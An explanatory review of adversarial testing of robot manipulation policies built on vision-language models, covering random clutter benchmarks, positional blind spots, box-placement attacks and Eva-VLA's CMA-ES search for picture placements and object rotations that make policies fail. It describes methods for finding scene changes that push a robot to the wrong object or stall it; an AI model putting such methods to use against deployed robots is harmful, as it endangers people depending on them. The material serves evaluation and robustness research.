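# Worst-case search over distractor objects and surface textures in robot manipulation

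## Manipulation policies, distractors and the difference between average and worst case

Robot manipulation is the use of a mechanical arm and gripper to pick up, move, open or place things. In much current work, the arm is controlled by a learned policy, a program that takes in camera images (and often a written instruction) and outputs movements. It is usually trained on recordings of people operating the robot. Such policies can fail because of changes that look irrelevant to a person. If an unrelated mug is in a new spot or the tabletop has a different pattern, the arm may go to the wrong object, drift off or stop. Worst-case search looks for these failures automatically by varying the scene, running the policy, and keeping the variations that most reduce its performance. The results can look very different from those of randomly rearranging the same scene, partly because the worst result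 in any set is at least as bad as the average.

### From camera image to movement

A policy runs in a closed loop. The camera takes a picture, the policy computes an action, and the motors carry it out. The next picture shows the arm, and perhaps an object, in a new position, and the cycle repeats many times a second until the robot finishes the task or time runs out. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Each action is a short list of numbers. In the format that *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes, three numbers shift the gripper, three rotate it, and a seventh opens or closes it.

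Visual feedback is often less frequent than this suggests, because many policies output a "chunk" of several future actions from a single image. In the tests of *PAIR* (2026), the policy OpenVLA-OFT carries out eight actions before it processes a new image. At twenty actions a second, the robot would move for 0.4 seconds based on an old image.

If the gripper arrives a centimetre off, the next image shows the error and the policy can correct it. But a wrong early movement can also lead to images unlike anything in the training data, where the policy's next output is even less reliable. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists this compounding of errors among the things that set robot safety apart from the safety of text-only models. A distractor, meaning an object in the scene that the task does not require the robot to touch, may therefore cause a failure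 even if it disturbs the policy only once, at the wrong moment.

Most of the policies in the recent experiments are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA builds on a pretrained vision-language model, takes images and a written instruction as input, and outputs actions. Li and colleagues describe three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into a series of vectors, a language backbone (a large transformer trained on text) that combines these vectors with the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into motor commands. The policy is a conditional distribution π(a | o, l): the probability of each action a, given the observations o so far and the instruction l. Developers train it mostly by imitation, adjusting the model until it assigns high probability to the actions of human demonstrators.

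The language instruction lets one policy do many tasks, and it determines which object on the table is the correct one. But the imitation objective doesn't specify which parts of the image matter, so anything in the image that correlated with the demonstrated movements can influence the policy's output.

### Scoring, and LIBERO

Many of the searches run on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built to study robots that learn one task after another. Each task has a goal written as a logical condition, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and the simulator ends the rollout as a success once the condition holds. Partial credit does not exist. Four suites of ten tasks each are in common use:

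- Spatial: put a bowl on a plate, with two identical bowls in the scene that differ only in where they stand.
- Object: pick up and place a different object in each task.
- Goal: the same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time.
- Long: ten longer tasks.

Every task comes with 50 human demonstrations.

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes the standard test. The policy starts once from each of 50 stored initial states per task, which makes 500 rollouts per suite. Each rollout is limited to 280 steps for Spatial and Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, or 14 to 26 seconds at 20 steps a second. Recent policies come close to a perfect score on this test. In *E0.5* (2026), the policy of that name succeeded in 1,978 of 2,000 rollouts, or 98.9%. That figure is an average over 50 starting arrangements per task and does not measure how the policy would perform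 from other arrangements.

### Two failure rates

Let x stand for the scene parameters, the numbers that a search may change: object positions, object angles, surface colours. Let p(x) be the probability that a rollout in scene x fails. It is a probability, not a yes or no, because the same scene can turn out differently from one attempt to the next; many policies sample their actions, and real hardware is noisy. Then:

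> average-case failure rate = E[p(x)], with x drawn at random from a stated distribution D
>
> worst-case failure rate = max p(x), over all x in an allowed set S

Suppose a policy never fails on a clear table but always fails when a mug stands in one particular patch, which makes up 1% of the table's area. A mug anywhere else has no effect. Adding a mug at random raises the policy's average failure rate from zero to 1%, but raises its worst-case failure rate to 100%. A tester who tries twenty random placements will probably see no failures, because each placement misses the patch with probability 0.99, so all twenty miss it with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%.

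Both numbers are correct. The tester needs 299 placements for a 95% chance of hitting the patch at least once. If the policy fails there only half the time, a test of twenty placements will show no failures about 90% of the time. A tester who sees one failure still does not know where the patch is or how far it extends.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that, for any rare failure, it takes at least 1/ε random trials to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. They studied simulated cars and a simulated walking body. The median walking agent fell once in about 110,000 random starts. Their search needed about 33 attempts to find a fall, using a predictor trained on the falls of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often.

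A real experiment closely resembles the mug example. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction, the target, the camera and the robot's starting pose fixed and moved one irrelevant object around the table. They call a region a blind spot if the failure probability there exceeds the average over the whole table by a set margin. All five VLAs they tested had blind spots, in different places for different policies, and neighbouring positions tended to have similar failure probabilities. On average, between 15% and 58% of rollouts failed, depending on the policy and benchmark. The harm therefore comes in patches, as in the invented example, but the real patches have softer edges and the policy also fails outside them.

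The worst-case failure rate is also easy to overestimate. If a policy fails 5% of the time in every scene and is run once in each of 200 scenes, it will fail in about ten of them. Each of those scenes will have an observed failure rate of 100%, although the true worst case is 5%. A search that keeps the worst scenes will therefore collect chance failures along with real weak points, and only new rollouts in the same scenes can tell them apart.

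An and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they divided the table into 49 cells and gave each method 980 rollouts to find the dangerous ones. An adaptive method, which ran five rollouts per cell and spent the rest on the ten that looked most dangerous, reached an average F1 score of 0.500. F1 combines the share of flagged cells that were dangerous with the share of dangerous cells that were flagged. Running twenty rollouts in every cell and ranking the cells with a likelihood-ratio test reached 0.678. They attribute this difference to the adaptive method committing to unreliable estimates from only five rollouts per cell. Fully random placement scored 0.410, which is harder to explain because it also put about twenty rollouts in each cell.

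### The allowed set, and why it must be feasible

A worst-case figure means little unless the reader knows the set S that was searched. Enlarging S can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. In the mug example, a rule that keeps the mug out of the bad patch lowers the worst case from 100% to zero without any change to the policy. Researchers choose very different sets. An and colleagues move an object over a flat region, while *Eva-VLA* allows an object any orientation in three dimensions because cups get knocked over.

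The search has to exclude scenes in which the task is impossible. The easiest way to make a robot fail at picking up a bowl is to put the bowl out of reach or wall it in, and an optimiser will find this solution unless a rule prevents it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in mazes, where a program rewarded only for the navigating agent's low score builds mazes whose goal no one can reach. The paper's solution is to add a second agent and reward the program for the gap between the two agents' scores. An impossible maze then earns no reward, because both agents fail.

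For tests of a finished policy, the corresponding rule is to admit only feasible scenes, in which the instruction still makes sense and the task can still be done. The most convincing evidence that a scene is feasible is a person completing the task in it. An and colleagues provided some of this evidence when human operators, to help retrain the policies, steered the arm through the task with the distractor inside the blind spots and recorded successes there.

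Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, do not require the task to stay solvable. They place boxes around a robot arm with the stated aim of leaving no path to the goal. Five boxes placed this way reduced the success rate of three conventional planning programs and two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, to zero. With five boxes placed at random, the VLAs still succeeded in 43% and 52% of trials. The attack works very well, but the zero is almost useless as a measure of a policy's judgement, because a perfect policy would also score zero.

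Moving a distractor can invalidate the instruction as well as the geometry. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the two bowls are identical, and the robot can tell which one the instruction refers to only by their positions. If the spare bowl is moved to the place the instruction describes, it is no longer clear which bowl is the wrong one. Showing that a harmful scene is feasible also does not establish how often it would occur in use.

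### What a search can use, and what it looks for

Searches differ in how much of the policy they can use. A black-box search receives only the policy's actions, or only the success or failure of each rollout. An and colleagues used only success or failure. *Eva-VLA* also compares the actions in the altered scene with those in the original, which gives the search some guidance before anything fails. This guidance is imperfect because there are many good ways to reach for a bowl, and a changed movement may be one of them. A white-box search uses gradients computed through the policy to find how small changes in the image would change the action, and follows the most harmful direction. This suits textures, where the search may adjust thousands of colour values at once. It suits object positions less well, because a gradient through the policy alone does not include how moving the object changes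 the image or how the physics then unfolds. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "white-box" more broadly than the robot searches do, for any use of a system's internals, including mathematical proof.

They also differ in which failure they look for. An untargeted search accepts any failure, but some failures are more specific. In a wrong-target failure, the robot goes to an object or place other than the one required. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, show why this failure should be counted separately. They scored separately whether a VLA carried out a pick and whether it followed the instruction, and in their harder layouts the picking held up much better than the choice of object. In a stall, the robot stops, hovers or repeats a movement until time runs out.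 *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tests policies on a low-cost arm, has a category for repeated movements, the "repetition loop". Tang and colleagues saw a mixture of these behaviors in their boxed-in VLAs, which slowed down near an obstacle, drifted into it, and ended up oscillating or stuck.

LIBERO's score does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A robot that delivers the wrong bowl and one that freezes above the right bowl each count as one failure, because neither meets the goal condition before reaching the step limit.

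### Where the idea came from

Early research on fooling neural networks mostly edited pixels. Liu, Costantini and colleagues (2018) noted in *Robust Object Estimation using Generative-Discriminative Inference for Secure Robotics Applications* that an adversary with no access to a robot's images can still change the scene by moving one object in front of another, altering a surface or dimming the lights. In their tests, a standard object detector missed a Coke can in the dark, behind clutter and inside a brown wrapper, while their two-stage method still found it. They arranged these scenes by hand rather than searching for them, and their robot detected the object, estimated its pose and planned a movement in separate steps, so no single network mapped images to actions.

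*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reported a purer case of policies failing because of what they observe. In simulated contests between humanoids, a trained adversary beat strong opponents by flailing on the ground, in two of the games without touching them. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from these opponents, they became far more robust to it.

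Parallel work placed obstacles to attack motion planners, which compute a path from a geometric model of the robot and its surroundings. Vemprala and Kapoor, in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, showed that an adversary in the environment could make such a planner fail or take much longer. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used small physical changes to leave a planner without a valid path or send the robot into obstacles its sensors had missed. Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tried a false obstacle at every step of a wheeled robot's planned route and kept the one that caused the longest detour. The average delay in simulation was 36%. They sized the obstacle so that it would not block the way entirely, since they considered a complete block trivial.

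An obstacle can make a planner fail by blocking the arm's path, or by appearing to block it on the planner's map. A policy that turns images into actions has no such map, and a mug far from any sensible path can still change where the arm goes.

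## Random clutter: how much distractors hurt on average

The simplest way to measure how much stray objects matter is to scatter them over the table at random, run the policy and count the failures. This gives an average-case failure rate, because the scenes aren't chosen to make a particular policy fail. A worst-case search is worth the extra effort only if it finds something that random placement misses.

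### Six thousand cluttered scenes

In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) tested five VLAs this way in SIMPLER, a simulator that sets simulated arms and objects against backgrounds made from real images. Its standard tasks include picking up a Coke can, moving one object next to another, stacking cubes, and putting a spoon, a carrot or an eggplant in a given place. They added 1 to 12 objects to each scene, choosing them at random from 61 household items and placing them at random within the robot's working area.

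A few rules kept the tasks feasible. Objects had to be a minimum distance apart, with enough free space around the target for the gripper. Distractors could hide at most half of the target from the robot's camera and could not make the instruction ambiguous. These rules also excluded some placements that might hurt performance badly, such as an object touching the target.

Rasouli and colleagues then gave each scene a clutter score adapted from "feature congestion", a measure from research on human vision. It combines how much colour, contrast and orientation vary across an image at several scales. One camera can miss objects that stand behind others, so they computed the score from the robot's view and from directly above and combined the two. They sorted the scenes into bins by score and drew equally from each bin, for a total of 6,000 scenes. Very sparse and very crowded scenes are therefore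 more common than they would be if objects were dropped at random.

| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching a distractor | Rollouts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% |
| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% |

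OpenVLA and Octo ran only on the tasks that matched their training data, so the first three rows are the ones to compare. SpatialVLA lost the most, almost 35 percentage points.

The last two columns show that much of this clutter was physically in the way. Any contact with a distractor counted as a collision, but a rollout could still succeed after one. About four in five of π0's and CogACT's successes included a collision. The drop in success therefore combines the effects of a changed image and an obstructed arm, which the experiment does not separate.

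Success fell as the number of distractors rose to about five, then stayed roughly level up to twelve. It also dropped steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden, then levelled off for most policies, though SpatialVLA fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion. Success declined overall as the clutter score rose, with some irregularities in the most crowded scenes.

### How the policies failed

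Rasouli and colleagues divided the failures into those before reaching the target, while grasping it, and after the grasp. CogACT was better at reaching the right object but worse at grasping it. π0 grasped well, but when it missed the target it often missed by a lot, and in some rollouts it never came within half a metre.

Wrong-target failures were common. In one scene the robot picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and in another a blue can of Spam instead of a green can of 7UP. Other failures were close to a stall, as when the gripper kept grasping and releasing a Pepsi can without lifting it. These are examples, and the simulated experiment gives no count of wrong-target failures.

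In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) examined that proportion in much harder scenes. They generated 1,000 simulated household scenes in which a robot must pick up one object from among others. To ensure that each scene was feasible, they kept it only if a planning program with full knowledge of it could complete the task. The best of five general-purpose policies succeeded in 18.0% of the scenes, and π0.5 in 14.1%. With five or more distractors near the target, every policy succeeded less than half as often as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, approaching or grasping the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in success between sparse and crowded scenes.

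CogACT and π0 have nearly the same average success rate in the SIMPLER scenes, but they often succeeded in different ones. At least one of CogACT, π0 and SpatialVLA solved a reported 67% of the scenes, and CogACT and π0 both solved about 45% of those. (Rasouli and colleagues describe the 45% as a share of CogACT's successes, but the three policies would then have solved more than 67% of the scenes between them.) If the 45% is a share of the 67%, CogACT and π0 both succeeded in about 30% of all scenes. The figure would be about 23% if their successes were unrelated, so they share some difficulties, but far from all. Some of the difference in which scenes they solved may be luck.

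By contrast, Guru and colleagues stress that policies with very different designs failed in "highly correlated ways". They suspect this is because all of these policies were fine-tuned on robot data in which such cluttered scenes are rare. The two findings are compatible, because two policies can both tend to reach for the wrong object but do so in different scenes.

### LIBERO-Plus: added objects, moved targets and new textures

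Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, applied random changes to the forty LIBERO tasks. They tested seven kinds of change separately, from camera angle to the wording of the instruction. Two of them matter here:

- **Object layout.** Either new objects appear in the scene, from a set of 416, or the target itself starts in a different position and orientation. The relations that the instruction depends on stay the same, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" is still next to it.
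- **Background textures.** Either the surroundings change, for example from a painted wall to a brick one, using a collection of 950 textures, or the table or floor gets a new surface.

The published benchmark started as 14,000 variants, 500 for each suite and each kind of change. Several policies were run on them, and the variants that all or most of the policies solved were removed, which left 10,030. The benchmark is therefore not a plain random sample. For layout changes, this filtering lowered the scores of the ten policies by only 1.4 to 4.5 points.

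| Policy | Unaltered LIBERO | Layout changes | Background textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 31.9% | 81.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 68.9% | 81.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 74.2% | 93.3% |
| ABot-M0 (tested October 2026) | 96.75% | 79.08% | 94.05% |

The last row comes from *RoboSeed*, in which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the policy on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and tested it once on each variant. The policy solved 1,206 of 1,525 layout variants (79.1%) and 1,012 of 1,076 texture variants (94.1%). *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports a higher layout score, 89.9%, and almost the same texture score, 93.6%.

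The better policies thus seem to handle random textures well, with some exceptions. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) solved only 55.6% of the background variants, although its overall score of 69.2% is close to OpenVLA-OFT's. The paper attributes the low background score to overfitting to the colours and lighting of the training images. Progress on layout is also uneven. *StellaVLA* (2026), which gives the policy an example demonstration, beat its comparison policy by 10.1 points overall but by only 0.1 points on layout, where the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

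The layout score combines the effects of adding objects and moving the target. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, adding objects barely affected π0 and four other policies, while moving the target hurt them badly. They conclude that the policies had largely learned where the target usually stands. Another test supports this conclusion, since success fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. For example, one robot told to pick up the butter still went for the alphabet soup.

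This complicates the good result for added objects, because new objects will hardly disturb a policy that heads for a memorized location, but such a policy won't help when the target could be anywhere on the table. Reliance on memorized locations may also help explain why π0 lost 24 points to clutter in SIMPLER and very little to added objects in LIBERO, although the two tests also differ in their tasks, their objects and how π0 was trained.

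### Number and resemblance

Most distractors drawn from a large random pool look nothing like the target. In *WorldAug*, Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) tested how much resemblance matters on a real robot. One arm picked up coloured blocks and placed them on a mat, and a second, mobile robot rearranged the scene between attempts. The team recorded 480 demonstrations this way, with varied target positions and up to 11 distractors, and fine-tuned π0.5 on them.

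With no distractors, and the target anywhere in the workspace, the policy succeeded in 23 of 24 rollouts. With all 11 other objects on the table, it succeeded in 16 of 24. Kabir and colleagues then ran another 432 rollouts with one, two, four or six distractors that shared either the target's colour or its shape, but not both.

| Distractors | Target position | One distractor | Six distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
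| Same shape, different colour | Nearly fixed | 92.86% | 77.78% |
| Same colour, different shape | Nearly fixed | 85.71% | 20.83% |
| Same shape, different colour | Varied | – | 72.22% |
| Same colour, different shape | Varied | – | 16.67% |

Six objects of the target's colour reduced performance far more than eleven objects of mixed colours. The policy seems to rely mostly on colour to tell the target from the rest. The samples are small, averaging about 27 rollouts per condition, but a gap of more than 50 points is too large to be chance. No colour has more than four members in the set of twelve training objects, so the scenes with six distractors must have included duplicates or unfamiliar objects, which makes the comparison with the eleven-object test less direct. The same is true of shape, so this does not explain the difference between the colour and shape conditions.

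*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) compared random and similar distractors in SIMPLER, with 200 rollouts per setting. When 18 similar objects surrounded a spoon, π0 placed the spoon on a towel in 43.0% of rollouts. When distractors differed from the target only in some attribute, far fewer were enough to lower success. Told to move the "spoon with green handle", π0 succeeded 85% of the time with no such distractors and 57% with four.

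On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, a moderate number of distractors slightly raised the success rate. Song and colleagues suggest that a somewhat cluttered table looks more like the policies' training images. An empty table is therefore not always the easiest scene, and the difference in success rate between a clear and a cluttered table can understate how much an unlucky arrangement lowers it.

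Clutter can also make it harder for a policy to tell similar objects apart. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested π0.5 with a red block in place of a red apple. On a tidy table, the policy correctly left the block alone in 85% of trials, but it did so less often in more crowded scenes.

The most extreme lookalike is a second copy of the target. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, included this case in tests of a small grasping policy. An instruction such as "pick up the can" would be ambiguous with two identical cans, but this policy receives an outline of the object it should grasp. The outline also stops the image encoder from mixing the target's features with those of anything else in the picture. They tested 65 household objects 16 times each:

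| Scene | Trained on 250 demonstrations | Trained on 2,500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 56.63% | 80.00% |
| One random distractor | 50.19% | 71.35% |
| One copy of the target | 49.23% | 74.13% |
| Two to five random objects | 46.73% | 67.21% |

The results do not support Niu and colleagues' description of the lookalike as particularly challenging. It hurt slightly more than a random object for the policy with less training and slightly less for the one with more, and both differences are small enough to be chance. A single object of either sort lowered performance by six to nine points, even though the policy's input identified exactly which object to grasp. This is probably because the extra object can block the gripper or hide part of the target. If so, some of the performance drop in every clutter experiment is not caused by mistaking one object for another.

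### What training on clutter repairs

Rasouli and colleagues also ran π0 on a real arm, in 216 scenes with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors. They had fine-tuned it on 42 demonstrations for each of four skills, all without distractors. It succeeded in 47% of the scenes, coincidentally the same rate as in simulation, and sometimes went for the wrong object with only one distractor on the table. Adding 45 demonstrations with distractors for each skill raised success to 65%. Collisions fell from 38% to 27% of scenes, and failed grasps from 29% to 23%. They considered this a limited gain, given that training and testing used the same types of object.

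Recording demonstrations takes time, so an overlapping team, Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025), tried editing existing ones in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*. They started with nine recordings per skill, each with eight distractors. Their software finds the objects in an image, uses the instruction to identify the target, and outlines the others. It then either erases distractors and fills in the background, gives them a new texture, or replaces one with a different household object drawn by an image generator. The target stays unchanged, so the recorded movement is still correct for the edited image.

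They fine-tuned four versions of π0 and ran each on the same design of 216 real scenes:

| Training data added to the clean demonstrations | Success | Collision | Reached for a wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Recordings with eight distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Recordings at five levels of clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Edited versions of the eight-distractor recordings | 64% | 15% | 10% |

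The first and third rows repeat results from *Distracted Robot*, so they are not independent confirmation. The fourth row is new. Editing cut wrong-object reaches from 34% to 10% of scenes and also reduced collisions, but it helped less with grasping. On the simplest skill, picking up an object, the policy trained on edited images succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the policy trained on real recordings at all levels. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues explain that the edits never move the target, so the policy does not learn to grasp it in new positions. The edits also turned nine examples per skill into 54, so some of the gain over the unedited recordings may come from having more data rather than more varied data.

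Training on a large set of varied scenes can nearly eliminate the average drop in success rate caused by random variation. Ma and colleagues trained ABot-M0 on both clean and randomised scenes in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. It succeeded in 85.88% of 5,000 clean rollouts and 85.12% of 5,000 randomised ones. The effect was smaller in LIBERO. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings, which included added objects but no moved targets, and its layout score rose from 68.7% to 77.6%.

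### What a random sample misses

These experiments used scenes chosen without looking at where each policy was weak, which makes the averages fair but limits what they can show.

An average does not determine how the failures are spread. Write m for the average of p(x), the failure probability in scene x. If each scene gets a single rollout, every result is a failure with probability m, whether p(x) is the same everywhere or varies wildly. A failure rate of 53%, like π0's in SIMPLER, could mean that every scene is close to a coin toss. It could also mean that the policy always fails in 53% of scenes and never in the others. Running each scene twice would distinguish these cases, because

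> probability of failing both times = m² + Var(p)

which is 28% in the first case and 53% in the second. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their single rollout per variant cannot measure this. The same uncertainty remains after a repair. The 10% of scenes in which the policy trained on edited images still reached for the wrong object could be scattered bad luck, or a few arrangements that fool it every time.

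A failure that depends on both an object and its position is even easier to miss than the mug's bad patch in the earlier example. Suppose a patch of the same size, 1% of the working area, always causes a failure, but only when one particular item out of the 61 in *Distracted Robot* lies in it. About one in a thousand scenes with six or seven random objects would contain that combination, so 6,000 scenes would include about six, or one per task. Those failures would add at most a tenth of a percentage point to the average failure rate, and with thousands of other failures in the results, nobody would have reason to look at them.

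Experimenters can target a policy's weak points by guessing what they might be. Kabir and colleagues found the problem with same-coloured objects because they chose to vary colour. *RoboPRO* (2026) places obstacles in the space the arm moved through in a successful demonstration, so the policy has to steer around them. This makes the scenes harder for every policy, but it would miss an object off to the side that misleads only one of them.

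Kabir and colleagues propose using the policy's failures to choose which scenes to set up next, and mixing in broad random variation so that the robot does not practise only on known mistakes. They have not yet tried this. They suggest testing it by giving both methods the same number of recordings and comparing the resulting policies on layouts that neither has seen.

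## Eva-VLA: searching for where to put a picture and how to turn an object

Kabir and colleagues propose using a robot's failures to choose its next scenes, and *Eva-VLA* does something similar in simulation. Liu, Ruan and colleagues take a LIBERO task, change one thing about the scene, run the policy and score how badly the change disrupted it. An optimiser then picks new scenes close to the most disruptive ones.

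Two of the changes matter here (the paper also varies the lighting):

- **Picture placement.** An ordinary flat image, such as a barcode, lies on the table. The image itself stays the same, and the search changes only its position, which takes two numbers.
- **Object rotation.** An object starts the task in a different orientation, which takes three angles.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues require the picture to be prominent in the camera's view and within the robot's main working area. A margin of one third also keeps it away from the edges of the table's surface image. If the margin applies on every side, the picture stays within the central ninth of the surface. They chose this region partly because a picture has more influence there, so "random" placement in their results covers only positions where a picture is likely to matter.

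### What counts as a bad scene

Each scene x gets a score, which in outline is:

> score(x) = how far the actions differ from those in the unaltered scene + a large bonus if the task fails

A policy that completes 96% of its tasks will often succeed in all ten of the first scenes, and then a search that scored scenes only by failure would have no basis for choosing where to look next. The difference in actions still ranks these scenes, because a picture that makes the arm swerve briefly scores higher than one that has no effect.

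This score is a sensible guide for picture placement. The right way to pick up a bowl doesn't depend on a barcode beside it, so a large change in the actions is probably a mistake. But a mug lying on its side needs a different grasp from one standing up, so when the search rotates objects, a policy that adapts correctly also gets a high score. The early search may therefore move towards orientations that require a new movement, whether or not they confuse the policy. Once some scenes fail, the bonus guides the search instead.

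### How CMA-ES chooses the next scenes

The optimiser is CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over the scene parameters, a cloud of probability that is densest at its centre. Each round has four steps, which Hansen (2016) sets out in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*:

1. Draw a batch of scenes from the Gaussian.
2. Run the policy in each scene and rank the scenes by score.
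3. Move the centre of the Gaussian to a weighted average of the top scenes, usually about half of the batch, with the most weight on the highest-ranked.
4. Change the width and shape of the Gaussian so that it favours the directions in which the top scenes lay.

Here is one round with invented numbers. Suppose the search is placing a picture, the Gaussian is centred on the middle of the table, and its standard deviation is 10 cm in both directions. The failure bonus is 100. The search draws six positions:

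| Position (cm to the right, cm forward) | Outcome | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 6) | Failure | 100.9 | 1/2 |
| (6, 9) | Success | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| (6, −6) | Success | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| (−6, 3) | Success | 0.3 | – |
| (3, −12) | Success | 0.2 | – |
| (−12, −9) | Success | 0.1 | – |

The new centre is

> right: 12/2 + 6/3 + 6/6 = 9 cm
>
> forward: 6/2 + 9/3 − 6/6 = 5 cm

so the next batch will cluster around (9, 5), most of the way to the position that caused the failure.

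The Gaussian's shape changes too. The old one had a variance of 100 cm² in each direction and no correlation between them. Measured from the old centre, the three selected positions have a weighted variance of 90 cm² to the right and 51 cm² forward, with a covariance of 48 cm². If the search weights the old and new values equally, the updated variances are 95 and 75.5 cm² and the covariance is 24 cm². The distribution is now an ellipse stretched along the diagonal from near left to far right, so the next batch will explore that diagonal more than the other one.

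The search measures these distances from the old centre. If it measured them from the new one, the variance to the right would be only 9, and the cloud would shrink sharply just as it started to move in a useful direction. Hansen warns that methods that measure from the new centre can converge too early, especially with small batches.

A separate rule sets the overall size of the cloud, and with it the length of the steps. Both grow when the centre keeps moving in the same direction and shrink when successive moves cancel out, which often happens near a peak.

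CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so changing the bonus in the example from 100 to a million would leave the new centre at (9, 5). The bonus only has to be large enough to rank every failure above every success. When the whole batch fails, the difference in actions decides the order again, and the search moves towards the scenes that change the robot's movement most, which aren't necessarily those in which it fails most reliably.

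### Budget and noise

Liu, Ruan and colleagues use 10 samples per round for 50 rounds, or 500 scenes per search. At one rollout per scene, a search takes less than four hours of robot time even on the Long suite, where a rollout can last 26 seconds. This is easy to run in simulation, but on hardware someone would also have to reset the table 500 times.

Failure rates rose steeply in the first 20 rounds, then more slowly, and levelled off between rounds 40 and 50. More rounds of the same search would probably have added little. The search may still have missed the worst scene, because CMA-ES can converge to a local maximum. The optimised failure rates are therefore best read as lower bounds on the worst case.

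Chance failures can mislead the search. π0.5 fails in about 4% of rollouts in unchanged scenes. If each scene gets one rollout, a batch of ten harmless scenes will include at least one such failure about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96^10). The failed scene then ranks first and pulls the centre towards it. These pulls should mostly cancel out over many rounds, since chance failures can occur anywhere, but Hansen notes that the rule for step length works less well when scores are very noisy.

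The final figures are less affected by chance. They come from 500 rollouts per suite, as in the standard LIBERO test, so one chance failure cannot make a harmless setting look harmful.

### Clean, random and optimised failure rates

The first version of the paper tested OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and a later one added π0.5. These are average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites:

| Policy | What changes | Unaltered scene | Random setting | Optimised setting |
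|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Picture | 23.5% | 33.2% | 71.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Picture | 4.7% | 21.2% | 56.6% |
| π0.5 | Picture | 4% | 12% | 46% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 23.5% | 55.7% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 4.7% | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| π0.5 | Object | 4% | 35% | 86% |

The paper describes the object change for the two OpenVLA policies more broadly, as a "3D transformation", so the last three rows may not be exactly comparable with one another.

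Putting a picture in a random place lowers π0.5's performance by eight percentage points, and searching for the worst place lowers it by another 34. A test with only random placements would therefore make the policy look fairly robust. Ordinary changes in appearance also seem to have little effect in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for general-purpose robot policies. Performance fell by less than 5% when two basic tasks were tested with ten backgrounds and four table textures.

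Even without a search, rotating the object does much more harm. A random orientation makes π0.5 fail about a third of the time. An average-case test therefore reveals the problem here, but not how severe it can get.

Performing well on unaltered scenes also does little to protect a policy. OpenVLA-OFT fails about a fifth as often as OpenVLA on unaltered scenes, but an optimised picture makes it fail more than half the time. π0.5 resists pictures better than both older policies but has the highest failure rate of the three under optimised object changes.

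With an optimised picture, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 45.0% of rollouts on the Spatial suite, 47.6% on Object, 57.8% on Goal and 75.8% on Long. Liu, Ruan and colleagues suggest that disturbances compound over longer sequences of actions. Much of this effect would occur even without compounding, because longer tasks have more steps that can fail. If a task consisted of two independent steps, each with the Object suite's failure rate, the robot would fail the task 73% of the time.

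### What the random column leaves out

These results show that the policies do much worse in some settings than in others. They do not show how much CMA-ES helped find the bad settings, because the random column is an average over randomly drawn settings, whereas the optimised column is the result of 500 attempts to find a bad one.

A fairer comparison would give random sampling the same budget by trying 500 random settings, keeping the worst, and running it again to rule out luck. In the earlier mug example, 500 random placements would have a more than 99% chance of hitting the bad patch at least once, so a tester could find the worst case without an optimiser.

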